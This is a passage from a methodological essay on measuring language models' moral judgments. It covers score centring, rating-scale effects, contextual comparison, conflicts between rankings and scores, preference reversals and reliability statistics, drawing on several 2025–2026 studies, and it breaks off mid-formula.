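| Outcome | Model X: score | Model X: centred | Model Y: score | Model Y: centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 95 | +7 | 70 | +8 |
| Virtue | 92 | +4 | 66 | +4 |
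| Utilitarian | 90 | +2 | 68 | +6 |
| Deontological | 88 | 0 | 60 | −2 |
| Libertarian | 75 | −13 | 46 | −16 |
| Average | 88 | 0 | 62 | 0 |

X gives every outcome a higher score than Y does, so the raw scores exaggerate how much more X favours the libertarian outcome. X scores that outcome 29 points higher than Y does, and even higher than Y scores care, but after centring the gap on the libertarian outcome is only 3 points.

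Some of the remaining difference comes from how widely each model spreads its scores. The standard deviation of X's five scores is 6.9 and that of Y's is 8.7. Dividing the centred scores by these gives −1.88 for X and −1.85 for Y, which almost eliminates the difference. But dividing by the standard deviation can remove too much. It gives a model that scores all five outcomes between 80 and 81 the same spread as one that scores them from 20 to 90. Researchers should therefore report the centred scores as well as the standardised ones.

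Centring scores on each model's own average changes one conclusion about the six models in O'Doherty's study. DeepSeek-R1 gave libertarian outcomes the lowest raw average, 55.7, followed by GPT-4.1 with 57.1. But R1 also had the lowest average across all outcomes, 78.6, compared with 82.6 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 therefore had the stronger relative preference against libertarian outcomes, scoring them 25.5 points below its own average, while R1 scored them 22.9 points below its own.

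If every model scores every outcome, subtracting each model's overall average gives the same framework averages as centring within each dilemma. Centring by dilemma is still useful because it removes differences between dilemmas that affect all five scores, such as lower scores in a famine where every option is grim. It also helps when models refuse some dilemmas, because a model that skips the grim ones will have a higher raw average regardless of how it rates the frameworks.

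Like ranks, centred scores add up to a fixed total, so one outcome can rise only if others fall. They also depend on which outcomes the researcher included. If the libertarian outcome were missing from the table, X's average would rise to 91.25 and its centred score for care would fall from +7 to +3.75, even though its raw score for care would be the same. Centred scores also can't show that a model scores all five outcomes as bad, so the results should include the raw average too.

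### The same judgment on a different scale

Three experiments in 2026 tested whether models' scores convert proportionally to other scales, so that a 70 out of 100 becomes 7 out of 10 or 3.5 out of 5. Scores would convert this way if they measured a judgment precisely.

Jo and colleagues used 16 scales, combining two formats (whole numbers or decimals), four lengths (3, 5, 11 or 21 points) and two kinds of numbering (centred on 0 or without negative numbers). Five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 comments. To compare scales, the researchers converted each score r on a scale from a to b to

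z = (r − a) / (b − a),

which runs from 0 to 1. They then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one feature.

| Feature changed | Average shift in z | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Length | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Numbering | 0.085 | 20.3% |

The categories are the bottom, middle and top thirds of the scale. An average shift of 0.098 equals almost 10 points out of 100. Some of this shift is unavoidable rounding, since a 3-point scale has no point at 0.3. Changing the format shifted scores by 0.146 on 3-point scales but by 0.078 on 21-point scales. Some of the shift may also be sampling noise, because the open models ran at a temperature of 1 and could have given different scores if rerun on the same scale. Toxicity scores were the least stable, with 29% to 40% of comments changing category, compared with 8% to 10% of film reviews.

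A rubric, which breaks a judgment into parts and describes what to look for in each, made almost no difference. This suggests that the models varied in how they turned a judgment into a number, and that vague criteria were not the main problem. More reasoning reduced the average shifts by only 0.006 to 0.016.

Kim and colleagues compared 12 scales with a scale from 0 to 5. Some of the 12 were deliberately strange, such as 0.74 to 1.48. GPT-5-mini graded its own answers to problems in mathematics, science and programming and to more open requests. Across six sets of tasks, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100 when only the scale changed, and 5.7% moved by more than 20. For the ordinary scale from 0 to 100, 244 of 2,284 scores (10.7%) moved by more than 10 points, according to the published counts. Average scores changed less, by between 0.3 and 4.1 points depending on the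 task, so an average can be fairly steady even when many individual scores change.

Scores changed more often in four sets of tasks that required judgment, such as assessing writing, than in four with checkable answers (19.9% against 11.8%). This should worry anyone who collects morality scores, but the comparison covers only eight sets of tasks, and the rates in the two groups overlap. In Arena-Hard, which asks for an assessment of chat replies, 9.9% of scores changed, compared with 14.6% for competition mathematics.

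The choice of model mattered more. When Kim and colleagues compared the strange scale with the scale from 0 to 5 on two sets of problems, more than 10 points separated 5.3% of scores from Qwen3.7-Plus and 99.1% of scores from the small Llama-3.1-8B. Telling GPT-5-mini to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer also helped, especially when correctness was clear. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, this instruction reduced the share of shifted scores from 64.8% to 3.2% in mathematics, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% for chat replies. The result for chat replies is probably the better guide to moral dilemmas, which have no answer key.

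The first two experiments were about scoring texts and answers, so applying their results to morality is an inference. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items, including 25 from Scherrer's moral scenarios, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which falls when two raters order items differently and also when one is consistently more generous. For two raters and n items,

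ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + MS_E + (2/n)(MS_R − MS_E)),

where MS_I reflects differences between items, MS_R differences between the raters' averages, and MS_E whatever remains. If people score three items 40, 60 and 80 and a model scores them 60, 80 and 100, the ordinary correlation is 1. But MS_I is 800, MS_R is 600 and MS_E is 0, so the ICC is 800/1,200, or 0.67.

| Scale | ICC, all 150 items | ICC, 25 moral items | Average gap, moral items |
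|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.891 | 9.5% of the scale |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.843 | 10.5% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.857 | 9.7% |

These figures compare the students' average with the models' average. Agreement was highest on the scale from 0 to 5, but only slightly higher than on the scale from 0 to 100, and two of the six models showed higher agreement on 0 to 100. The moral task also required raters to consider the coherence of the reasoning and the depth of understanding, not just morality. The table gives little reason to abandon a scale from 0 to 100.

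Li and colleagues also compared each model's scores from 0 to 5 with its own scores from 0 to 100, and found an average ICC of 0.953 on the full set of moral scenarios. This suggests that changing the scale hardly matters when the items differ greatly, as they do in a set that includes both killing a wounded enemy and refusing to. It matters much more when a dilemma has five defensible outcomes, because the same error is then larger relative to the differences between their scores. Suppose changing the scale adds an error with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the items' true scores have a standard deviation of 35, the ICC is about 35²/(35² + 8²), or 0.95. If they have a standard deviation of 7, like the scores for the dry wells, it is about 7²/(7² + 8²), or 0.43.

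Researchers can check whether the choice of scale affects the scores by repeating some of their dilemmas on a scale from 0 to 10. If the care and libertarian outcomes are 30 points apart on the 0-to-100 scale and 3 points apart on the 0-to-10 scale, the choice of scale isn't responsible for the gap.

### When one kind of good affects the score for another

People can call a deed, a sentence or a watch good without confusing moral, grammatical and economic value. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models also keep these apart. They began with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling counterfeit cancer medicine. They made one set of 68 sentences by writing four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. For another set, they added an irrelevant object at four price levels, such as a $25 Casio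 or a $7,500 Omega worn by the nurse during the kidney donation.

One group of people rated the morality of the first set from −10 to 10, and another group rated its grammar. The two groups' ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05). The models rated one kind of value at a time, in batches of ten sentences. For economic value, the researchers used retail prices as the correct answer. The correlations for five of the models were as follows.

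| Model | Grammar ratings: with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: with human morality ratings | Economic ratings: with price | Economic ratings: with human morality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

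Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a correct sentence about paying for clean water in villages at 9.29. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini rated grammar mostly accurately, but for every model in the table, economic ratings rose with the morality of the act.

The economic result is somewhat less clear than the grammatical one. The researchers describe the task as rating the economic value of each sentence, so a model might have counted the worth of the deed as well as the price of the watch. They also have no human economic ratings to show whether people would do the same.

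To find the cause, Cho and colleagues examined the internal activity of three open models. They subtracted the average activity for sentences about bad acts from the average for good ones to get a direction that corresponds to moral value. Reversing the activity along this direction while Qwen2.5 7B rated economic value raised the correlation between its ratings and price from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so the moral information had been interfering with the economic judgment. The overlap between moral and economic value was already present in versions of the models without post-training, so training a model to be a well-behaved assistant can't be the only source.

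The interference mostly ran in one direction, since neither grammar nor price had much effect on the morality ratings. For all five models in the table, those ratings correlated with human ones at 0.97 or more. This is reassuring for anyone who collects morality scores, but the high correlations come from acts at opposite moral extremes and could hide shifts of a few points between similar outcomes. The study also didn't test qualities that matter more in a dilemma, such as how practical a plan is or how pleasant its result sounds.

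A model's moral judgment of an outcome can also affect its rating of how workable that outcome is. Suppose a researcher suspects that libertarian outcomes get low morality scores because they sound unworkable, and asks a model to rate workability too. If moral disapproval lowers both ratings, workability will seem to explain the morality scores even if it had no influence on them. Human ratings of workability avoid this particular circularity.

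### What else is on the list

People's moral ratings also depend on what they compare an act with. Allen Parducci reported in *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968) that people judge a misdeed more severely when it follows a series of minor ones. Birnbaum used misdeeds from Parducci's work, and students who rated them individually gave pocketing a waitress's tip an average of about 5.2 for wrongness on a scale from 1 to 9. The same act would probably have seemed milder in a list of crimes.

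Parducci explained such effects with range-frequency theory, which Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) later applied to judgments of students' exam results. According to this theory, a rating is a compromise between an item's position in the range of the list and its position in the order:

rating = w × R + (1 − w) × F.

R is the item's distance from the lowest item, divided by the distance between the lowest and the highest. F is the share of the other items that lie below it, and w is the weight given to R. Suppose an act has a wrongness of 50 in someone's mind. The other acts have values of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 100 in one list, and 0, 70, 80, 90 and 100 in a second. R is 0.5 in both lists, but F is 4/5 in the first and 1/5 in the second. The person's view of the act is the same in both, but if w is 0.5, they rate it 65 out of 100 in the first list and 35 in the second.

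Models evidently don't apply this formula using only the outcomes in the list. The libertarian outcome usually came last in O'Doherty's lists of five, which would make both R and F equal to 0, yet its average score was 61. The models must have been comparing it with something worse than the other four outcomes. Their scores may still depend partly on the list, and a researcher can test this by changing the other outcomes. If a libertarian outcome scores 60 beside four attractive alternatives and 75 beside four cruel ones, the 15-point difference comes from the change of list.

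Scores still depend on comparisons even when each outcome is scored in a separate conversation, with no list. In a well-known demonstration, one group of people rated how large the number 9 is from 1 to 10, another group rated 221, and 9 received the higher average. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) repeated this in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* and obtained averages of 6.03 for 9 and 4.31 for 221. On a scale from 1 to 1,000, the order reversed, with averages of 29 for 9 and 218 for 221. About half the participants who rated 9 answered "9" whichever scale they used, so the original result came largely from the scale. But people also rated −2 higher than 2 on a slider without numbers, probably because only −2 made them think of negative numbers.

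A model that scores outcomes in separate conversations may judge each against different comparisons. It may compare an outcome about sharing water with other neighbourly acts, and one about a war with atrocities, so a score of 80 for each doesn't necessarily mean that it would rate them as equally moral if it compared them directly. Numbers in the text may also influence the score. If an outcome mentions that 80 of 100 households keep their water, a model might score it near 80 for that reason alone. Changing the text to 160 of 200 households would keep the proportion the same and show whether the number had influenced the score.

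Researchers can include the same two reference acts in every prompt to give all the outcomes a common comparison. One could be neutral, such as tying one's shoelaces, and the other clearly wrong, such as poisoning a town's well. If their scores stay near 50 and 5 in every dilemma, researchers can compare the other scores across dilemmas with more confidence. If tying one's shoelaces scores 50 in one dilemma and 75 in another, the model has used the scale differently in the two.

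## When the ranking and the scores disagree

In the experiment by O'Doherty and colleagues, GPT-4.1 ranked the utilitarian outcome first more often than any other, but gave utilitarian outcomes only its fourth-highest average score, behind care, virtue and deontological ones. A researcher would conclude that GPT-4.1 is utilitarian from the first places alone, but that it prefers care and virtue from the scores alone. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also ranked the utilitarian outcome first more often than the care outcome, although they gave care their highest average score.

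### First places and averages

The outcome that ranks first most often can still have a lower average score, because the average also depends on how much an outcome wins or loses by. Suppose a model scores the care outcome 90 in each of five dilemmas, and scores the utilitarian outcome 95, 95, 95, 60 and 60. The utilitarian outcome wins three of the five dilemmas but averages 81, compared with 90 for the care outcome. This can happen even if the model's ranking matches its scores in every dilemma.

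The two bad scores in this example are extreme, but GPT-4.1's results could arise without such extreme scores. With five outcomes, one can come first more often than any other without coming first in most dilemmas. Here is an invented set of 18 dilemmas in which the deontological outcome always scores 87 and the libertarian outcome always scores 57.

| Number of dilemmas | Utilitarian | Care | Virtue |
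|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 80 | 94 | 92 |
| 5 | 80 | 92 | 94 |
| Average of all 18 | 85.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4.1's average in the study | 85.9 | 91.6 | 91.6 |

The utilitarian outcome comes first seven times, care six times and virtue five times. Yet the utilitarian average is only the fourth highest. All five averages are within half a point of GPT-4.1's. The utilitarian scores have a standard deviation of about 7, which is also realistic, since the published figures for the other five models range from 4.1 to 9.8.

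Average ranks show a similar discrepancy. According to O'Doherty and colleagues, care had an average rank of about 1.7 in the two reasoning models and 2.7 in the four non-reasoning models. If the libertarian outcome always came fifth, the other four outcomes would have an average rank of 2.5, so care would be slightly below the middle of this group in the non-reasoning models, even though they gave it their highest average score. Many narrow losses and a few large wins could explain this too. However, some average scores in the same comparison of model types don't match the figures for individual models, so the average ranks may also be wrong.

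### How to find a true reversal

In a true reversal, a single answer ranks outcome A above outcome B but gives B the higher score. For example, a model might rank the utilitarian outcome first and the care outcome second, then score them 85 and 92. Averages can't reveal this, so a researcher has to compare the ranks and scores for the same dilemma and run.

Five outcomes form ten pairs, so 54 texts and ten runs give 5,400 pairs per model. In each pair, the scores either agree with the ranking, reverse it or tie. Researchers should report ties separately from reversals, because a model has to rank one outcome above the other even when it scores them equally. O'Doherty and colleagues collected the data for this test but published only summaries, which don't resolve the puzzle of GPT-4.1.

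The result also depends on whether the model ranks and scores the outcomes in the same reply. If it does, it can fit its scores to its ranking, so a lack of reversals would be weak evidence that the two formats measure the same judgment. Separate conversations avoid this problem, but random sampling will cause some disagreement.

A researcher can measure that randomness by collecting two batches of rankings and comparing them. If the two batches disagree on 6% of pairs, and rankings disagree with scores on 7%, the format probably makes little difference. It probably makes a large difference if rankings disagree with scores on 25% of pairs.

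### Why a pooled correlation can mislead

O'Doherty and colleagues measured the agreement between ranks and scores with Spearman's correlation. Perfect agreement would give −1, because the best outcome has the lowest rank number and the highest score. The correlations were −0.78 for o3-mini, −0.77 for DeepSeek-R1, −0.75 for GPT-4.1, −0.70 for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and −0.64 for Phi-4. The researchers call the first three correlations high and the others moderate.

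These figures may understate the agreement. The paper describes one correlation "within each model", which suggests that the researchers pooled all the dilemmas. Suppose a model scores the outcomes of one dilemma 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75, and those of a grimmer dilemma 75, 70, 65, 60 and 55. If it ranks both sets in the order of their scores, the correlation within each dilemma is −1, but the pooled correlation is only about −0.54. In the pooled calculation, the score of 75 shared by the last-ranked outcome of the first dilemma and the first-ranked outcome of the second counts as a disagreement.

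The ordinary (Pearson) correlation has a simple formula for this effect:

r_pooled = r_within × √(W / (W + B)),

where W is the variance of scores within dilemmas and B is the variance of the dilemmas' average scores. Here W is 50 and B is 100, so the pooled correlation is −1 × √(50/150), or −0.58. Differences between dilemmas can only weaken the correlation, because they change the average score but the average rank is always 3.

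The dilemmas in the study probably differed much less than this. The published analysis of variance implies that their average scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points. But small differences matter when four of the five outcomes have similar scores. Suppose one dilemma has scores of 92, 90, 88, 86 and 61, a second has each score 3 points higher, and a third has each score 3 points lower. Even if the ranks match the scores perfectly within each dilemma, the pooled correlation is −0.82.

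The reported correlations are weaker than −0.82, but this could happen without the models reversing themselves, because score gaps vary between dilemmas and tied scores weaken the correlation further. A fourth-place outcome might score 88 in one dilemma and 70 in another. GPT-4.1 has one of the stronger correlations, which is mild evidence that frequent reversals aren't the cause of its puzzling result.

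Pooling can also exaggerate agreement when both measurements are scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 user prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores for quality over all replies, but only 0.27 within prompts. The pooled correlation was higher because some prompts had better replies overall, and both sets of scores reflected this. GPT-5 was much worse at identifying the best reply to a particular prompt.

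Researchers should therefore calculate agreement within each dilemma, for which Kendall's tau is convenient, and average the results. With five outcomes and no ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total of ten pairs. One reversed pair gives (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. To address the puzzle of GPT-4.1 more directly, researchers could calculate the share of answers in which the first-ranked outcome also has the highest score.

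### When models write their own outcome

Rankings and scores both depend on the outcomes that researchers provide. The models tested by O'Doherty and colleagues gave care and virtue the highest morality scores among the provided outcomes. But when the models wrote their own most moral outcomes, these resembled utilitarianism most and care second.

Almost any sensible plan for a drought, an epidemic or a budget crisis reduces suffering for many people, whatever its author's moral outlook, and so resembles utilitarianism. The resemblance therefore does little to confirm GPT-4.1's first places or to show that the models are utilitarians whose scores don't reflect it. The utilitarian ratings varied least (a standard deviation of 4.6), as they would if nearly every plan reduced suffering in this way. A typical outcome also resembled several frameworks, since the average ratings for the five frameworks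 and a sixth category, "other", add up to 325.

The provided outcomes could also cause the disagreement. A utilitarian outcome written to contrast with four others may sacrifice a few people for the benefit of many. A model writing its own outcome can avoid the sacrifice and help everyone. It would then score the provided outcome lower without denying that welfare matters most.

Some differences between themes support this explanation. In technology dilemmas, the models' own outcomes resembled libertarianism more than usual (an average of about 49, compared with 39 overall), but the provided libertarian outcomes scored lower than usual. In geopolitical dilemmas, the models' own outcomes resembled deontology more than usual (68 compared with 62), but the provided deontological outcomes received their lowest scores of any theme. The low scores may reflect the particular versions provided rather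 than the frameworks themselves. With only three dilemmas per theme, the differences could also be due to chance.

The models may also have misclassified their own writing. Readers who don't know who wrote the outcomes could label them instead. Researchers could then add each model's own outcome to the five provided ones and have the model score all six. If a model scored its own outcome 96 and the provided utilitarian one 86, and readers considered both utilitarian, the difference would have to come from something other than the framework.

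### Preference reversals in people

People also give conflicting answers when the form of a question changes. The best-known example comes from gambling experiments published by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. People choose between a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize, such as an 80% chance of $10, and a bet with a low chance of a large prize, such as a 20% chance of $40. They then state what each bet is worth to them. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher value on the riskier one.

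Some researchers conclude that people have no fixed preference between the bets and construct one when they answer. Others conclude that people do have one, but at least one of the questions measures it badly. If the first view holds for language models, "Does the model prefer care to utilitarianism?" may have no answer unless the question format is specified. If the second view holds, the question has an answer, and the researcher needs a better format to find it.

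O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that many apparent reversals could have a simpler cause, which is that stating a value is harder than choosing. Suppose a person prefers the safer bet and chooses it 90% of the time, but values it more highly only 60% of the time. For the two tasks to count as consistent, the researchers require only that both percentages fall on the same side of 50%. Here both are above 50%, so the person's underlying preference can be the same in both tasks.

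Combining different people can produce a reversal even if each person meets this requirement. Combining dilemmas can do the same. Suppose a model always ranks care above the utilitarian outcome in two dilemmas, but scores care higher in only 55% of runs. In a third dilemma, it always ranks and scores the utilitarian outcome higher. Care then wins 67% of the rankings but only 37% of the score comparisons, even though the same outcome wins most runs in both formats for each dilemma.

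When O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 747 earlier experiments, 80% to 90% were statistically compatible with stable preferences, but these tests have little power. For some of the experiments, the researchers had choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a stronger test under additional assumptions. That test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. People were more cautious when choosing in about half the groups and when stating values in the other half, so there was no general bias. Models are easier to study this way because a researcher can ask the same model both questions about the same dilemma hundreds of times.

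### Scoring outcomes separately or together

A model has to compare outcomes to rank them, but it can score each one in a separate conversation. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that people's preferences can reverse depending on whether they judge options together or separately. In one experiment, people considered buying a music dictionary with 10,000 entries and an intact cover, or one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. A torn cover is obviously a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000.

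The same could happen with moral outcomes. If the model scores outcomes separately, one that saves 4,000 households but breaks a promise might score below one that saves 2,000 and breaks none. When the model sees both, it can compare the numbers of households and might rank the first outcome higher. The scores and the ranking would then conflict because the model saw the outcomes separately in one case and together in the other, not because it gave scores in one and a ranking in the other.

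Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested the effect of separate ratings in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50, and fitted curves in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power ρ. A prize ten times as large gets a rating ten times as high if ρ is 1, but only about 1.6 times as high (10^0.2) if ρ is 0.2.

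When nine chat models rated each amount separately, ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, so even small prizes often received high ratings. Most also rated gains more strongly than equal losses. When two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated all the amounts together, their ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and the stronger response to gains disappeared or reversed. When the models chose between a gamble and a sure amount, their ratings generally explained the choices no better than the sums of money did.

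A curved scale alone changes the gaps between outcomes but not their order. Outcomes that combine benefits and harms are a greater concern. If a model gives more weight to benefits when it scores outcomes separately, an outcome with large benefits and large harms could move above a modest one. This inference comes from ratings of money and may not apply to moral judgments. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of the answer format should show all five outcomes in both tasks.

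### Ties, choices and reversals in language models

Most comparisons of ratings and choices come from research on using language models to judge other models' replies. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared scores from 1 to 5 with direct choices between two replies. The scores and choices conflicted in 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for the small Llama-3.2-3B.

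The researchers also counted a pair as conflicting if only the scores or only the choice tied, so many of these conflicts were not true reversals. They recorded a choice as a tie when the model changed its answer after the two replies swapped places. A model with position bias could therefore produce a "conflict" whenever its scores differed.

A 100-point scale generally reduced the conflicts. Wang and colleagues also replaced the single printed score with an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives care a 60% chance of scoring 90 and a 40% chance of scoring 85, and gives virtue a 90% chance of 90 and a 10% chance of 85. The most likely score is 90 for both, but the weighted average is 88 for care and 89.5 for virtue. With both changes, conflicts fell to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B and 23% for GPT-4o.

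A choice can therefore contain information that is missing from tied scores. Landesberg found strong evidence of this with GPT-5, which used only about 20 different values from 0 to 100. On 7,000 pairs of replies, its scores tied 59.8% of the time, but it declared a tie in only 3.9% of direct comparisons. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5's scores tied although one reply had a higher reference score. When it compared these replies directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of the pairs, and its answers were 78.5% accurate.

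In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) interprets the same kind of conflict differently. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compared 29 pairs of good replies 50 times each and also scored every reply 50 times. On a ten-point scale, the mean scores within a pair differed on average by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet the models still picked winners. Yagubyan concludes that a direct choice can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. But the replies averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room on the scale for a better reply to score higher, and the study had no independent measure of quality to check the choices against.

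Morality has no reference scores, but a researcher can ask a model to choose between tied outcomes in both orders, to test whether the order affects its choice. If the model scores care and virtue 90 each and chooses care both times, the scores are probably too coarse to show its preference. If it always chooses whichever outcome comes first, its choice is poor evidence of any preference.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, came closer to measuring true reversals. They gave six models a description of a customer's preferences and asked for the highest price the customer would pay for individual flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also showed the models two priced offers and asked how much one price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive.

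A model's answers about each offer should agree with its direct comparison of the offers. If one room is worth $300 to the customer and costs $200, the customer gains $100. If another is worth $260 and costs $150, the customer gains $110, so the second offer is better by $10. The model would reverse this preference if it answered, in a direct comparison, that the second room had to be $15 cheaper to be as attractive as the first.

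The researchers asked each question 15 times and counted a reversal only if both preferences were statistically clear. Each model made 48 comparisons. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B reversed one each, while Claude Opus 4.8 reversed six, the most of any model. Together, the models reversed 19 of 288 preferences, or 6.6%. However, the size of the preference differed detectably between the two methods in 211 comparisons, or 73%. If moral judgments behave similarly, the order of two outcomes will usually be safer to report than the distance between them. But these models were predicting what a customer would pay, which is quite different from judging what is moral.

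The evidence is mixed on which format to trust when they conflict. Landesberg's results favour direct comparisons. But Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that irrelevant features that appeal to a judge reversed about 35% of direct preferences, compared with only 9% of those based on scores. A direct comparison may make real differences easier to notice, but it can also draw attention to irrelevant ones, such as more polished writing.

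*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes that one part of a model evaluates the text and another converts the evaluation into the requested format. If so, the conversion could cause the ranking and the scores to conflict, which would make the conflict a response-form bias. For example, a model's internal evaluation could put care first while its scores put care second.

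A conflict between the ranking and the scores matters more when the scores are far apart. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons responsible for most of the measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering the overall ranking. If a model scores care at 91 and virtue at 90 but ranks virtue higher, we learn little about its priorities. Ranking the libertarian outcome, scored at 57, above care at 92 would cast doubt on the whole measurement. Researchers should therefore report the score gap for each reversal as well as the number of reversals.

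### Making numerical answers compete

Ordinary scores let a model approve of everything. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a survey that forces trade-offs while keeping numerical answers. It has five statements, which a respondent rates from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They concern whether it is acceptable to

- withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm,
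- let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient,
- use personal data without consent for the benefit of society,
- accept some risk to a few people to save many,
- restrict individual autonomy to improve general welfare.

Each of 39 models first rated its agreement with five statements freely. In each of the next 160 rounds, it had to choose one of 100 complete sets of five answers, all of which met a budget. In one type of round, for example, the answers a to e had to satisfy 2a + b + c + d + e = 12, so the sets (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 2, 2, 2) both qualified. Raising agreement with the first statement by one point meant lowering the other answers by two points in total. The statement that counted double changed from round to round. Some rounds counted points of disagreement instead of agreement for some statements, because a respondent's ideal answer to a moral question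 isn't always the highest number.

Choices under different prices can contradict each other. Suppose a model chooses (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) when the first statement has the double price. The set (1, 4, 1, 1, 1) would have cost only 9, leaving 3 points for more agreement, so the choice implies that the model prefers the first set. If it also chooses (1, 4, 1, 1, 1) when the second statement has the double price, that choice implies the opposite preference for the same reason. The test also checks for contradictions across longer chains of choices.

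Seror measured how far the budgets would have to shrink for a model's contradictions to disappear, and compared this with 1,000 sets of random choices from the same menus. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95% of the random sets. About two would pass by chance, so the result suggests that some models had fairly stable priorities. The test couldn't distinguish the other 32 from random choice at that threshold. Several models chose "Option 1" throughout. Failing the test doesn't prove that a model has no priorities, since a menu of 100 randomly selected sets may not include the one it would prefer.

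The models' direct answers in the survey also conflicted with their choices. Seror used the choices to estimate each model's ideal answers. When the models answered freely, they tended to agree less with using data without consent, restricting autonomy and letting machines make moral decisions than these estimates implied. Models may be more cautious when they have to endorse such a statement directly. However, the estimates assume more consistency than most of the models showed. For the seven that passed the test, the estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale, and largely random choices could also produce such values.

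A similar design could test morality scores. In the dilemma of the dry wells, a model could choose between complete sets of scores for the five outcomes, with a limit on the total so that raising the score for care means lowering the score for the utilitarian or libertarian outcome. This would show which scores the model lowers first, but it would also add a trade-off that the original question didn't contain. Two outcomes can both deserve 90, so a lower score for one might reflect the limit rather than a changed judgment of that outcome.

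## Testing whether answers repeat and survive rewording

If a model scores a care outcome 92 and a libertarian one 57, a researcher needs to know whether it would give the same scores again (repeatability) and whether it would still give them if the question were reworded (stability). O'Doherty and colleagues tested repeatability by running every prompt ten times. Agreement across the runs was high, as measured by Cronbach's alpha for the scores and Kendall's W for the rankings. But they describe only one form of the question, so neither statistic could show how much the answers depended on that form.

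### Agreement among ten runs

To calculate Cronbach's alpha, a researcher adds up each outcome's scores over all k runs. If the runs agree, some outcomes build up high totals and others low ones, so the totals spread widely. If the runs are unrelated, high and low scores partly cancel. The formula is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − (V₁ + … + V_k)/V_total),

where V₁ to V_k are the variances of the scores in each run and V_total is the variance of the totals. Ten identical runs with variance V have totals with variance 100V, so alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 10V/100V), or 1. Ten unrelated runs have totals with variance 10V, and alpha is 0.

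The six models had alphas between 0.982 and 0.996. O’Doherty and colleagues note that a value above 0.9 usually counts as excellent, but this convention is too lenient for ten runs. Alpha describes the reliability of all ten runs together, so it rises with their number. If the runs have equal variances and an average correlation of r with each other,

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Ten runs with an average correlation of only 0.47 would reach an alpha of 0.9. For k runs with an alpha of α, the average correlation is α/(k − (k − 1)α), so ten runs with an alpha of 0.982 have an average correlation of 0.982/(10 − 9 × 0.982), or about 0.85.

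That is still a high correlation, but the researchers probably pooled all five outcomes, and if so, the libertarian outcomes alone could produce it. Suppose a model would score the libertarian outcome 61 and the other four 86 each, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The differences between the outcomes have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 25², or 100, and the error has a variance of about 17.6. Two runs would then correlate at 100/117.6, or 0.85. A high alpha is therefore weak evidence that a model consistently scores care above virtue.

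Kendall's W measures how well m runs agree when each ranks the same n outcomes. Add up the ranks that each outcome receives, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

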